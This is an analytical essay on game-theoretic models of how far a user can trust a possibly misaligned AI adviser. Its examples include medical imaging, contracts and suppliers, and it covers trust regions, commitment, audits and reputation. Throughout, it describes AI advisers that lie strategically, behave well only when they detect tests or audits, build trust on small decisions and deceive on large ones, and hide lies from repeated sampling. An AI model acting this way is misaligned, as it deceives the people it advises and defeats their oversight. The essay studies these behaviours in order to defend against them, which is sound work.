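With two states, a belief is a single probability and the trust region is an interval around the receiver's starting belief. Dworczak and Smolin's example is a doctor deciding whether a patient needs further tests. An AI system reads an X-ray and reports the probability that the patient is sick, and the doctor forms her own estimate from an interview. Each estimate is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the two are independent given the patient's true condition. The doctor's payoff is 1 if she tests a sick patient or sends a healthy one home, and 0 otherwise.

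If α is at most one half, she should ignore the AI. Above that, the lower end of the trust region is

[√((1 − α)(1 + 2α)) − (1 − α)] / 2α

and the upper end is one minus this number:

| α | Reports taken at face value | A report of 99 per cent counts as |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | none | 50 per cent |
| 0.6 | 45 to 55 per cent | 55 per cent |
| 0.75 | 36 to 64 per cent | 64 per cent |
| 0.9 | 24 to 76 per cent | 76 per cent |
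| 0.99 | 8 to 92 per cent | 92 per cent |

The upper limit of 64 per cent at α = 0.75 is the AI's average belief when it makes a high report, taken across aligned and hostile advisers. An aligned AI reports more than 64 per cent whenever its belief is above 64 per cent, which happens 36 per cent of the time, and its average belief in those cases is 82 per cent. A hostile AI makes such reports whenever it thinks the patient is probably healthy, which happens half the time, and its average belief is then 25 per cent. Weighting the aligned cases by 0.75 × 0.36 = 0.27 and the hostile ones by 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125 gives an average belief of 64 per cent. If the doctor set the limit any higher, she would trust high reports more than is justified on average.

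Suppose her own estimate is 20 per cent and the AI reports 99 per cent. If she took the report at face value, combining it with her own estimate would put the probability of sickness at 96 per cent. Counting the report as 64 per cent lowers this to 31 per cent, so she doesn't order the tests. At α = 0.75, whatever the AI reports, she orders them only if her own estimate is at least 36 per cent.

If missing a sick patient is worse than testing a healthy one, the interval moves upward. The doctor trusts high reports more because she would test most patients who are likely to be sick anyway, so a falsely high report changes fewer of her decisions. A falsely low report can do more harm, so she becomes more sceptical of low reports.

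Dworczak and Smolin suggest turning the rule into a written protocol that sets in advance the range of outputs staff may use directly. An output outside that range would either be treated as the nearest permitted value or lead to a second reading. They see a parallel in how hospitals mostly use imaging AI today, as a second reader or for triage rather than as the sole judge.

The calculation assumes that the doctor's estimate is independent of the AI's report. Dworczak and Smolin cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions made even experienced radiologists less accurate. If the doctor reads the report before forming her own estimate, it influences her twice, first when she forms the estimate and again when she adjusts it, and the limit applies only to the adjustment. She can avoid this by recording her estimate before she reads the report.

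### Why the receiver need not bind herself to the rule

The trust region looks like a rule the doctor would have to force herself to follow. She decides beforehand to treat a report of 99 per cent as 64 per cent. When an AI that is probably aligned then tells her that the patient is almost certainly sick, it seems she would be tempted to give the report more weight.

Dworczak and Smolin show that she has no such temptation if she expects the worst from a misaligned AI. She responds the same way to every report above 64 per cent, so a hostile AI gains nothing by choosing one over another. It can spread its reports over the whole range in proportions that leave her, by Bayes' rule, with a belief of exactly 64 per cent after any of them. It sends more false reports of 99 per cent than of 70 per cent, because it takes more of them to offset an honest 99. The hostile AI never sends a report inside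 the region, so she can take reports there at face value. Her rule is therefore what she would choose after reading the report, and the two strategies form an equilibrium.

The proof of this general result assumes that the adviser has finitely many possible beliefs and the receiver has finitely many possible kinds of private information. For two states, Dworczak and Smolin construct the equilibrium directly. They also show that the hostile adviser's problem is mathematically the same as that of an adviser that must report honestly with probability at least α and can choose the rest of its reporting rule.

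A real misaligned system may not spread its lies in this way. If it always sent exactly 99 per cent, a doctor who knew this could do better by distrusting 99 and believing 90. The trust region is for a doctor who doesn't know how the system lies. Using it gives her at least the guaranteed payoff on average, whatever the system does.

### Two actions leave no middle course

The doctor benefits from a partly trusted report because she can combine it with her own estimate. A user who has no information of her own and can only adopt or decline gains nothing from partial trust. If she would adopt at a belief of either 64 or 99 per cent, capping her belief at 64 doesn't change her decision. If the cap is low enough to change it, she never adopts. Dworczak and Smolin prove that such a user should trust either every report or none, except at the exact threshold, where both are optimal.

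To find the threshold, let G be the average gain from adopting in the cases where the adviser's information favours adoption, counting the other cases as zero. Let L be the average loss from adopting in the cases where it favours declining, again counting the rest as zero. Following the adviser earns αG − (1 − α)L. Without advice, she earns either 0 by declining or G − L by adopting, whichever is larger. Following is better only if

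α > max(L, G) / (L + G)

In the proposal example, G is 0.3 and L is 0.7, so the threshold is 0.7 / 1 = 0.7, as before.

The threshold is one half when L and G are equal and higher otherwise. A receiver who already has strong reasons to prefer one action needs a more trustworthy adviser, because a hostile one could talk her out of a choice that is usually right. If a bad contract cost her 3 instead of 1, L would be 2.1 and the threshold would rise to 0.875. If she could cancel a bad contract after losing only 0.5, L would be 0.35 and the threshold would fall to about 0.54.

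### How little alignment can still be enough

The threshold of one half in the medical example also comes from having only two states. With more states, an adviser can be useful at a much lower α. Dworczak and Smolin define the *minimal viable alignment* as the highest α at which a hostile adviser can still make every report uninformative. For N states, it lies between 1/N and 1/2, and its exact value depends on what the adviser can know.

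Suppose a user must choose one of four suppliers. Exactly one is reliable, each is equally likely to be that one, and the adviser knows which. An aligned adviser names the reliable supplier, and a hostile one names one of the other three at random. If the adviser is aligned with probability α = 0.3, the named supplier is reliable with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.7/3, or about 0.23. The user should choose the named supplier, even though the adviser is more likely to be hostile than aligned.

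The hostile adviser can't prevent this. To make the advice uninformative, it would have to ensure that how often each supplier is named doesn't depend on which one is reliable. The aligned adviser alone ensures that the reliable supplier is named at least 30 per cent of the time, so each of the four suppliers would have to be named at least that often in every state. This is impossible because the total would be at least 120 per cent. At α = 0.25 the total is exactly 100 per cent, and the hostile adviser can just make the advice uninformative. With two suppliers it can do so up to α = 0.5, because every lie then names the same wrong supplier.

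The low threshold depends on the adviser being unable to report the exact opposite of what it sees. Suppose instead that the adviser sees only clues for or against a supplier, and that both kinds are equally strong and equally common. A hostile adviser can then report every clue as its opposite, and at α = 0.5 the true and false reports cancel out. Dworczak and Smolin give a symmetric example in which the threshold stays at one half however many states there are.

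Even when α is above the minimum, the advice may not help with a particular decision. The theorem guarantees a benefit only when any change in the receiver's beliefs is worth something to her. If the user had to pick one of the four suppliers, the advice would raise her chance of success from 0.25 to 0.30. But suppose she could also buy from nobody, and that she would gain 1 from a reliable supplier and lose 1 from an unreliable one. She would then buy only if she were more than 50 per cent sure that the supplier was reliable, so advice that made her 30 per cent sure wouldn't change her decision. Nor would the advice help if she already had a contract with one of the other suppliers and the cost of switching were equivalent to a 0.1 chance of success, because switching would raise her chance by only about 0.07. An AI adviser that is probably misaligned is therefore most likely to be useful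 when she must choose one of many options and has no strong reason to prefer any.

### What the receiver must know about the adviser

These thresholds assume that the receiver knows how good the adviser's information is. In the proposal example, suppose that an aligned adviser judges contracts correctly only 80 per cent of the time, and a hostile one has the same information but reports the opposite. G falls to 0.10 and L to 0.50, so the threshold rises from 0.7 to 0.83. A user who knows that α is 0.8, but wrongly thinks the adviser is infallible, expects to gain 0.10 by following its advice but loses 0.02 on average.

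She therefore has to judge alignment and competence together. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats both as uncertain and examines when an AI system's mix of alignment, accuracy and reach justifies delegating a decision to it. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) consider restricting the AI's discretion and the information it receives.

Assuming hostility is easier to defend, but it may lead her to ignore advice that would have helped, because training an assistant to sell gives it a reason to become an advocate but no obvious reason to want the customer to decline good offers. In the proposal example, this happens only when α is between 4/7 and 0.7, and if the misaligned adviser is really an advocate, she gives up at most 0.09. If she instead used the 4/7 threshold and the misaligned adviser turned out to be hostile, she could lose up to 0.13.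 She seems to lose little by being cautious here, but she can lose much more when her default is to accept. If 60 per cent of proposals were good, she would ignore the adviser at any α below 0.6. At α = 0.5, if the misaligned adviser were really an advocate, she would give up an average gain of 0.2 from the aligned adviser's advice.

The guarantee also covers only the effects that the report has through the decision in the model. If a user pastes an assistant's code into her system, or gives the assistant information it can use later, a misaligned assistant may harm her in ways that her payoffs in the model don't include. Dworczak and Smolin are optimistic about using AI for high-stakes decisions only if a human keeps the final say.

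### When α cannot be estimated

For a single decision, a receiver who is uncertain about α can use its expected value. The payoff from any fixed rule is a weighted average with weights α and 1 − α, so if she thinks α is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, she can act as if it were 0.75. She still needs grounds for the numbers she averages, and testing the adviser may not provide them.

Suppose a user thinks a system is aligned with probability 0.5, openly misaligned with probability 0.2, and misaligned but well behaved during tests with probability 0.3. If the system passes a test that any openly misaligned system would fail, α, her probability that it is aligned, rises to 0.5/0.8, or 0.625. Passing a thousand more such tests leaves α at 0.625, because the two remaining kinds of system behave identically on them. A second user who started with 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 would reach 0.75 after the same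 test. If the threshold for following advice is 0.7, the second user follows it and the first ignores it, and more tests of this kind would not settle their disagreement.

*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a system's behaviour depends on cues that it is being evaluated, a finite set of behavioural tests may not be enough to identify whether it is aligned. The argument assumes that some possible systems behave identically in every test and differently elsewhere, but it doesn't show that such systems are likely. A user with independent reasons to think they are rare can therefore still have a high α.

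Better tests can also help. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (2025) models testing as a game between an evaluator and a possibly misaligned AI. In a well-designed evaluation, the AI can't distinguish testing from deployment, so it can't save its misbehaviour for deployment. The user then no longer has to allow for a system that behaves well only in tests. A misaligned adviser can have reasons to build a record of good advice in real use, so such a record doesn't avoid the problem altogether.

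If she knows only that α lies in a range, then under the worst-case approach she should use the lowest value, because the guaranteed payoff from any rule never falls as α rises. With a range of 0.6 to 0.95, she acts as if α were 0.6 and declines every proposal. If she can't rule out values near zero, the trust region shrinks to her starting belief and she ignores the adviser on every question.

She can still calculate how high α would have to be and judge whether it is that high. For the contract she can cancel at a loss of 0.5, the threshold is 0.54 instead of 0.7, and she may be able to accept that α is at least that high without estimating it precisely. If she is confident that a misaligned adviser would advocate adoption, she can act on a warning not to adopt without estimating α.

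## Does it help if the adviser can commit to how it will report?

If the adviser commits to a reporting rule, the receiver knows in advance what it will say in each state. She can then apply Bayes' rule to the message whatever the adviser wants, so she doesn't need to estimate α. In cheap talk, she has to infer the rule from the adviser's interests.

### What an advocate gains by binding itself

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) uses the example of a judge who wants the right verdict and a prosecutor who wants a conviction either way. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The prosecutor chooses the investigation, including whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, and the law then requires him to report its full outcome. He can therefore design the investigation in his favour but can't hide or distort what it finds.

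The numbers are those of the proposal example. Suppose an advocate binds itself to say "adopt" for every good contract and for a fraction z of the bad ones. After reading "adopt", the receiver believes the contract is good with probability 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7z), which is at least one half as long as z is no more than 3/7. The advocate therefore chooses z = 3/7. It recommends all the good contracts, which are 30 per cent of the total, and an equal number of bad ones. The receiver adopts 60 per cent of proposals although she knows that 70 per cent are bad. Half of those she adopts are bad, so her average payoff is 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, the same as without an adviser. (At a belief of exactly one half she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she then adopts. By lying slightly less often, the advocate could make her strictly prefer to.)

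No reporting rule could get her to adopt more than 60 per cent of the time. Her beliefs after the various messages must average to the prior, 0.3, and she adopts only when her belief is at least 0.5, so she can adopt at most 0.3/0.5 of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the average is the only constraint, so any set of beliefs that averages to the prior can be produced by some rule.

Uncertainty about the adviser can produce the same signal as commitment. If 4/7 of advisers are aligned and 3/7 are advocates, a receiver who draws one at random will read "adopt" for every good contract and for 3/7 of the bad ones. This is the α of 4/7 at which she was indifferent between following a possible advocate and declining. If a smaller share of advisers were advocates, she would gain from following the advice. A committed advocate, however, chooses to recommend bad contracts as often as he can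 while she is still willing to follow his advice.

Commitment makes the advocate's messages informative again but still not useful to her, because the gain goes to whoever chooses the rule. If she could choose it, she would set z at 0 and earn 0.3.

A more demanding user gets more accurate advice but is no better off. If she loses 3 from a bad contract instead of 1, she adopts only when she is at least 75 per cent sure the contract is good, so the advocate has to lower z to 1/7. She then adopts 40 per cent of proposals and earns 0.3 − 3 × 0.1 = 0. But she can benefit less demanding users if the advocate must use the same rule for everyone. Suppose half the users lose 3 from a bad contract and half lose 1. With z = 3/7, only those who lose 1 would follow the advice, and adoption would average 30 per cent. With z = 1/7, everyone follows it and adoption is 40 per cent, so the advocate prefers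 the stricter rule, and the less demanding users earn 0.2 each.

If the adviser can prove that a good contract is good, commitment can hurt the receiver. Without commitment, an advocate would produce the proof whenever it had one, so she would take silence to mean that the contract was bad, and she would earn 0.3. With commitment, it could bind itself to stay silent about every good contract and 3/7 of the bad ones, and to admit that the rest were bad. Silence would then serve as a recommendation to accept the contract, and she would earn 0. *Rules and Commitment in Communication* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2021) tested the prediction that commitment has opposite effects on communication depending on whether claims are verifiable. Laboratory subjects responded to commitment broadly as predicted, though not all of them did.

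### How much a committed AI leaves for the user

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) applies Bayesian persuasion to an AI that advises a user on a question with many parts. The state is a string of n bits. For example, each bit could show whether one clause of a contract is safe. The user guesses every bit, and her payoff is the number she gets right. The AI sees the string and wants her to guess as many 1s as possible. It commits to a reporting rule, which she knows.

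The case of a single bit that is 1 with probability 0.3 is the same as the proposal example. She guesses right 70 per cent of the time with or without the advice. With more bits, she may gain from the advice, and Yachbes and Tardos put an upper limit on how much.

Let R be the average number of bits she guesses correctly with advice, R₀ the average without it, and S the average number she guesses as 1 with advice. A guess can be both correct and a 1 only if the bit is 1, so R + S can't exceed n plus the expected number of 1s in the string. The more often the AI gets her to guess 1, the lower this limit on her correct guesses.

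The AI can always obtain a certain number of 1s by using a decoy. It draws a second string from the same prior and shows her both strings without revealing which is real. Wherever at least one of them has a 1, she thinks the real bit is at least as likely to be 1 as 0, so she guesses 1. The AI's best rule must yield at least as many 1s as this one, and substituting that minimum for S gives

R ≤ (n + R₀)/2

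The AI's advice therefore removes at most half of the errors she would expect to make without it. Since she can get at least half the bits right from the prior alone, R is at most 3/2 times R₀.

If the bits are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each one as a separate proposal and leave her indifferent whenever it wants her to guess 1. If they are nearly independent, her gain is small. When the bits are related, a message about one also reveals something about the others, and the AI can't keep her indifferent on all of them at once. Yachbes and Tardos construct a six-bit example in which she gets 3.1 bits right without advice and 3.9 with it, a ratio of about 1.26. Under the AI's best reporting rule, one message leaves her certain of four bits and evenly undecided about the other two, both of which she guesses are 1.

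The largest possible ratio is between 39/31 and 3/2, but Yachbes and Tardos leave its exact value open. Their bound is an upper limit. It applies to the rule that is best for the user among those that are best for the AI, and she can be sure only of R₀. It covers a single AI that knows the entire state and wants 1s regardless of the truth, and a user for whom each correct guess is worth the same. (Several committed advisers raise different problems, which depend on how they compete.) Most importantly, the bound assumes that the AI can't depart from a rule the user knows, an assumption that Hasani Balyani and colleagues reject for language models.

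### Rules that bind only some of the time

*Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a sender that announces a reporting rule, which binds it only with probability χ. Otherwise the sender sees the state and sends whatever message it likes. The receiver can't tell whether the rule was binding.

In the proposal example, the advocate always says "adopt" when it escapes its rule. If the rule recommends a fraction z of bad contracts, the receiver reads "adopt" for a fraction χz + (1 − χ) of them. The advocate wants this total to be 3/7, so as χ falls it announces a more honest rule to compensate. At χ = 4/7 the rule must be completely truthful. Below that, no rule can persuade the receiver, so adoption drops from 60 per cent to zero, though she earns 0 at every value of χ.

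When the receiver has three actions to choose from, it can gain from the sender's loss of credibility. In the main example of Lipnowski and colleagues, a country's leader commissions a central bank report to persuade a firm to invest. The economy is equally likely to be good or bad. A large investment earns the firm 1 in a good economy and loses it 1 in a bad one, while a small investment earns it 3/4 or loses it 1/4. The firm therefore makes the large investment if it is at least 75 per cent sure the economy is good, none if it is at most 25 per cent sure, and the small one in between. The leader's payoff is 2 from a large investment and 1 from a small one.

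If the report is fully credible, the leader's best rule leaves the firm 75 per cent sure after good news and 25 per cent sure after bad news. The firm makes a large investment after good news and a small one after bad news. It earns 1/4 on average, the same as it would earn from a small investment with no report. If χ is only 2/3, good news under this rule is not convincing enough for a large investment, so the leader instead commissions a fully revealing report. Allowing for interference, the firm is then exactly 75 per cent sure after good news, and after bad news it knows to invest nothing.

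| Probability that the rule binds | Average investment | Firm's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 3/4 or more | 1.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 1.40 | 0.30 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| Below 2/3 | 1.00 | 0.25 |

The firm gains because the fully credible leader kept bad news deliberately vague, and a less credible leader has to make it precise to keep the good news believable. In the proposal example, the receiver has no such extra information to gain, because "decline" already means that the contract is bad.

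Lipnowski and colleagues prove that sudden collapses, like the one just below 2/3, occur for some prior and some χ whenever the sender can benefit from commitment. They rarely occur near χ = 1, so a small chance that the rule fails usually lowers the sender's payoff only slightly.

These results assume that the sender chooses its reporting rule based on how much the receiver trusts it. For example, a developer that loses customers to distrust might make its assistant more candid. If nobody adjusts the rule, no increase in candor offsets the assistant's lower reliability.

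With a moderate bias, commitment can help the receiver even when the adviser chooses its own rule. In the repair game, the adviser wants the amount to follow the state, so it also loses when it isn't believed. Before seeing the state, it would therefore choose to commit to reporting the full truth. Min (2021), in *Bayesian persuasion under partial commitment*, shows that in this game both sides can do better than in cheap talk even when the rule binds only some of the time. This holds however large the bias is, including above 1/4, where cheap talk conveys nothing. The advocate doesn't share this interest in accuracy, so it is only as accurate as it must be to be believed.

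### When the receiver sees only how often each message occurs

A user may be unable to check individual reports but still notice that an assistant recommends 60 per cent of proposals. Lin and Liu (2022), in *Credible Persuasion*, study which reporting rules a sender can commit to when others can observe only how often it sends each message. They call a rule credible if the sender can't gain by changing which messages it sends in which states while keeping the overall frequency of each message the same.

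Lin and Liu show that no useful rating is credible in one of their examples, where a dealer sells used cars and 30 per cent of them are good. The buyer's payoffs are the same as in the proposal example. The dealer gets 2 from any sale, 1 from keeping a good car and 0 from keeping a bad one. With full commitment, it would pass all the good cars and 3/7 of the bad ones, so that 60 per cent passed. But it could instead fail every good car and pass 6/7 of the bad ones without changing the pass rate. Its average payoff would then rise from 1.2 to 1.5, and a buyer who still trusted the rating would lose 0.6 on average.

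They contrast the dealer with a school that rates its students for employers. The proportions are the same, but the school gets 2 from placing an able student and 1 from placing a weak one. Swapping an able student for a weak one would lower its payoff by 1, so the rule that passes 3/7 of the weak students is credible. With two actions, credibility depends on whether the sender gains more from the favoured action in the states where the receiver also gains more. A hostile adviser has the opposite preference, and a normal rate of recommendations would not reveal its hostility.

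A pure advocate gains equally from adoption in every state, so swapping messages between states neither helps nor hurts it. Lin and Liu conclude that for such a sender every rule is credible once the message frequencies are public and fixed. This result is fragile because, like the salesperson's reports, it depends on exact indifference. The rule would be secure if the advocate slightly preferred to place good contracts, but the record would enforce nothing if it slightly preferred to place bad ones, perhaps because they paid a higher commission.

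If a user never learns whether past advice was right, she may be able to check only how often the adviser sends each message. *Dynamic Cheap Talk without Feedback* finds that when the states in successive rounds are independent, a sender can, without being detected, change its reporting in any way that keeps the message frequencies the same.

### A cost of lying

Lying may also directly lower the adviser's payoff. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) gives three reasons why it might: a later audit may lead to a penalty, falsifying evidence takes effort, and people seem to dislike lying for its own sake. Training that makes a system avoid false statements resembles the third.

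Suppose the adviser in the repair game loses k(m − θ)², in addition to its usual loss, when it claims that the best amount is m. Without this penalty, the adviser would respond to any discount by exaggerating more. The penalty limits this because each further exaggeration adds more to it than the one before. When the adviser exaggerates by e and the receiver subtracts e, a slightly higher claim reduces the adviser's usual loss at the rate 2b and increases the penalty at the rate 2ke. The two rates are equal when e = b/k. With b = 0.12 and k = 4, the adviser overstates by about $300 through the middle of the range, and the receiver subtracts $300 and learns the exact amount.

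The adviser gains nothing by exaggerating, but it can't stop, because if it told the truth, she would still subtract $300 and set aside too little. Kartik calls this language inflation. At the top of the scale the adviser has no room to exaggerate, so the highest amounts share messages and she can't tell them apart. Some of this pooling remains however large k, the penalty for lying, is. The reports approach the truth as k grows. As k falls towards zero, they become extremely inflated and much more of the range is pooled.

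This kind of honesty helps less with a yes-or-no choice. Suppose an advocate gains 1 from adoption and loses c by calling a bad contract good. If c is more than 1, it never lies and the receiver earns 0.3. If c is less than 1, it calls 3/7 of the bad contracts good, and she earns 0. She follows its recommendations with probability c, which leaves it indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The advocate's aversion to lying therefore doesn't benefit her unless c exceeds its whole gain from adoption. An assistant with a fixed aversion to lying could be truthful about small purchases and still mislead her about a large one, because the large purchase is worth more to it.

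A penalty for false statements also doesn't stop an adviser from leaving things out. Kartik extends the model to let the adviser be vague or say nothing without penalty. When the penalty for lying is very large, the receiver interprets silence as bad news, so the adviser can't hide bad news by staying silent, even if the conflict of interest is large. But this works only if she is confident that the adviser knows the answer. If an AI system might have missed the clause she asked about, she can infer less from its silence.

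### What could bind an AI

Commitment works as it does in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model only if the receiver can observe the reporting rule and the adviser cannot depart from it. The arrangements available for AI systems tend to provide only one of these conditions.

| Possible commitment | Can the user observe the rule? | Could the AI act differently when it matters? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | No | Yes, if the rule responds to signs of high stakes |
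| Published behaviour rules | She can read the text, but not what the model does | Yes, if training did not fully instil them |
| Audits | In part, through measured error rates | Yes, if it can distinguish an audit from real use |
| Repeated sampling | Only its answers to the questions she asks | Yes, if her samples differ noticeably from the real case |

A model with fixed weights follows a fixed rule, but that rule can depend on anything in the input, including signs of how much is at stake or whether anyone will check. The rule could be "Report truthfully unless the contract is large." Users also can't see the rule. If a developer wanted adoptions and its customers couldn't distinguish a z of 3/7 from a z of 1, the developer would have no reason to choose 3/7, and the customers would have no reason to believe that it had. *Persuasion for the Long Run* shows that a public record of past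 accuracy can sometimes replace a visible rule.

We can treat a published rule as binding with probability χ, the chance that the model follows it. But an average compliance rate may mislead. Suppose the rule is to tell the truth, and the model follows it for every good contract but only half the bad ones. It complies 65 per cent of the time, which is above the threshold of 4/7. Yet "adopt" raises the user's belief that the contract is good only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35), or 0.46, so she should decline. An advocate would have recommended the good contracts anyway, so only its compliance on bad ones matters.

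An auditor who has contracts of known quality can estimate z directly, but a very precise estimate is not necessarily best for the user. *Frequentist Persuasion* (2025) studies the prosecutor's problem when the judge learns the rule only from a limited sample, and finds that a little uncertainty about the rule makes the sender more informative than full observation does. Suppose a user tests an adviser on one contract she knows to be bad, and follows its later advice only if it says "decline". An advocate that must fix z beforehand will be believed with probability 1 − z, so it maximises (1 − z)(0.3 + 0.7z) and chooses z = 2/7. The user then earns about 0.07 on average, instead of nothing. With very many tests, the advocate could safely move back towards 3/7, and the user's gain would disappear.

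This calculation requires the adviser to use the same z in the test and afterwards. A system that recognises tests can use a different z in them and so satisfy any auditor. Whoever reports the audit may also choose which results to show. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) considers a sender that publicly commits to one experiment but can privately run more and disclose only some of the results. If selective disclosure would benefit the sender and the receiver is uncertain enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, the sender can't do as well as it would with full commitment. A developer might therefore benefit from letting an outsider run the tests and publish all the results.

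A user can exploit the randomness in the advocate's rule by asking repeatedly. *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2024) shows that, apart from special cases, a sender benefits from commitment exactly when it benefits from randomising. If a model decides afresh each time whether to lie about a bad contract, a user can ask about the same contract in five separate sessions and adopt it only if the model says "adopt" every time. If the model recommends a bad contract with probability z = 3/7, that contract would pass 1.4 per cent of the time, and she would earn 0.29 instead of 0.

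But a designer who expected such users would make the model lie more often. With z = 0.84, a bad contract passes all five sessions 3/7 of the time, and she is back to earning nothing. The designer could also make the lie depend on an irrelevant detail of the contract, such as the first letter of the supplier's name. The model would then give the same answer in every session, so she could not use its consistency to judge whether the answer was true.

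## Does a record of good advice show that the adviser can be trusted?

An adviser that isn't bound by any rule may still tell the truth now so that the receiver will believe it later. Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied a receiver who repeatedly takes advice from the same source without knowing whether it is a friend who shares her preferences or an enemy with the opposite ones, like the hostile adviser in the proposal example. After each decision, she learns whether the advice was right. The enemy does best to advise her accurately while the stakes are low, and to lie once it would gain more from deceiving her than it would lose by losing her trust.

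### Honest until it matters

Suppose a user consults the same adviser about two contracts. The first has the payoffs from the proposal example, and the second multiplies them by S. After deciding on the first contract, she learns whether it was good. The adviser is aligned with probability α and is otherwise an advocate, which gains 1 if she adopts the first contract and S if she adopts the second. The advocate discounts the later gain by a factor δ between 0 and 1.

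If α is above 4/7, she will follow a recommendation of the second contract unless the advice on the first has damaged her trust. When the first contract is bad, the advocate can recommend it anyway and gain 1. She then discovers that it was bad, concludes that she is dealing with an advocate, and ignores its advice on the second. If the advocate instead warns her against the first contract, it gains nothing now but keeps her trust. It then recommends the second contract, good or bad, and gains S. The advocate prefers the honest warning if δS exceeds 1.

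With α = 0.8, δ = 0.9 and S = 10, the user earns 0.3 on average from the first contract, as much as she would with an adviser she knew to be truthful. But afterwards she still puts the probability that her adviser is aligned at 0.8, because an advocate would have given the same advice. On the larger second contract, she earns 1.6 on average across both kinds of adviser, and loses 4 on average if hers is an advocate.

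She would be better off with an impatient advocate. If δ were below 0.1, the advocate would recommend a bad first contract, and her average payoff from that contract would fall from 0.30 to 0.16. But she could then tell from the advice on a bad first contract whether the adviser was aligned or an advocate before making the larger decision, so her average payoff from the second contract would rise from 1.60 to 2.16. At this α, an advocate's early honesty does her more harm than good whenever S is above 2.5.

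When α is lower, the advocate has to earn her trust before using it. At α = 0.5, advice about a single contract is worthless to her. If a second contract follows and δS is above 1, there is an equilibrium in which the advocate warns her against three quarters of bad first contracts and recommends the rest. A correct warning raises her belief in alignment to 4/7. She then follows a recommendation of the second contract just often enough to keep the advocate indifferent between warning her about a bad first contract and recommending it. On average, she earns about 0.21 on the first contract and nothing on the second.

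Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who study reputation in the handling of intelligence sources, describe this order as typical of such models: the adviser builds trust first and exploits it later. A user who starts an assistant on small purchases and gives it larger ones after a good year creates the same conditions. Raising the stakes slowly might help, since with δ = 0.9 the advocate lies about the first contract unless the second is at least 11 per cent larger. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), *Starting small to communicate*, one party controls the stakes, which start small and rise when the potential conflict of interest is large. But in that model the receiver privately knows how large the conflict is, so the result doesn't directly apply to a user who is unsure of her adviser's aims.

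### What a record proves

How much a good record should raise α depends on how a misaligned adviser would have behaved in the same period. Suppose an aligned adviser passes every check, and a misaligned one passes each check with probability q, independently of the others. After n passes, Bayes' rule puts the probability of alignment at

α / (α + (1 − α)qⁿ)

For a user who starts at α = 0.5, this gives:

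| q | After 20 passes | After 100 passes | After 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.89 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A record is therefore evidence of alignment only if the receiver later learns whether each piece of advice was right, and only if a misaligned adviser behaves differently from an aligned one while she is checking, so that q is below 1.

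The second condition poses a difficulty because the adviser chooses q. An advocate that recommends every contract passes a check only when the contract is good, so its q is 0.3. Three passes in a row then raise α from 0.5 to 0.97. The patient advocate with two contracts has a q of 1 on the first and 0.3 on the second. A user who estimates q from how misaligned advisers behave on small questions will overestimate how well a clean record predicts an adviser's behavior on large ones.

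A record of good advice is better evidence of competence than of alignment. An advocate can imitate an aligned adviser only if it can tell good contracts from bad ones, so a long run of correct advice shows that the adviser is competent, whether it is aligned or an advocate. This is useful to a user who doubts the adviser's ability but has other grounds for trusting its aims.

A user often gets incomplete feedback, and the adviser may influence which feedback she gets. If she declines a contract, she may never find out whether it was good. A hostile adviser can then warn her off good contracts without adding a visible error to its record, while an advocate that talks her into a bad contract is found out.

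Feedback seems to change how people use advice even when the adviser doesn't react to it. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) describes a pilot study by Doula and colleagues with 180 participants, in which an assistant attached an uncertainty signal to its recommendations. Telling participants after each item whether the assistant had been right, and scoring their own decisions, roughly halved their blind acceptance of wrong recommendations. The assistant's way of reporting was fixed, so the study doesn't show how an adviser with something to gain would respond.

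### How reputation misfires

The formula above assumes that an aligned adviser never fails a check. If an aligned adviser passes each check with probability 0.95 and a misaligned adviser passes with probability 0.9, twenty passes raise α from 0.5 to only 0.75. A single failure only halves the odds that the adviser is aligned, because aligned advisers sometimes fail too.

A misaligned adviser can exploit the trust that a record of good advice creates. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, summarises a model by Roland Bénabou and Guy Laroque (1992), who gave the advisers in Sobel's game imperfect information. A bad adviser then sometimes tells the truth, which builds its reputation, and sometimes lies, which uses up some of that reputation. A lie doesn't end the relationship, because the listener can't be sure that wrong advice wasn't an honest mistake.

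For example, suppose an aligned adviser mistakenly recommends 10 per cent of bad contracts and an advocate recommends all of them. A user who starts at α = 0.95 adopts a recommended contract that turns out to be bad. Her belief that the adviser is aligned falls to 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.05), or about 0.66. Given the aligned adviser's error rate, she should follow recommendations as long as α is above 0.64, so she keeps following them. A second failure would lower her belief to 0.16 and make her stop, though with a higher starting α it could take more failures.

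Morris focuses on an adviser who shares the receiver's aims but distorts her advice to avoid looking biased. His example is a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a bad way to address racism. If she says so, the policy maker she advises will think it more likely that she is racist and will discount her advice on other questions. She may therefore recommend affirmative action despite her conclusion. But if she would recommend it whatever she believed, the policy maker learns nothing from her recommendation.

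In the model, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the adviser sees a signal that is correct with probability γ. A good adviser shares the decision-maker's preferences, while a bad one always wants the action to be as high as possible. The decision-maker chooses an action equal to the probability he gives to state 1. He then learns the true state, revises his opinion of the adviser, and consults her once more about a new question.

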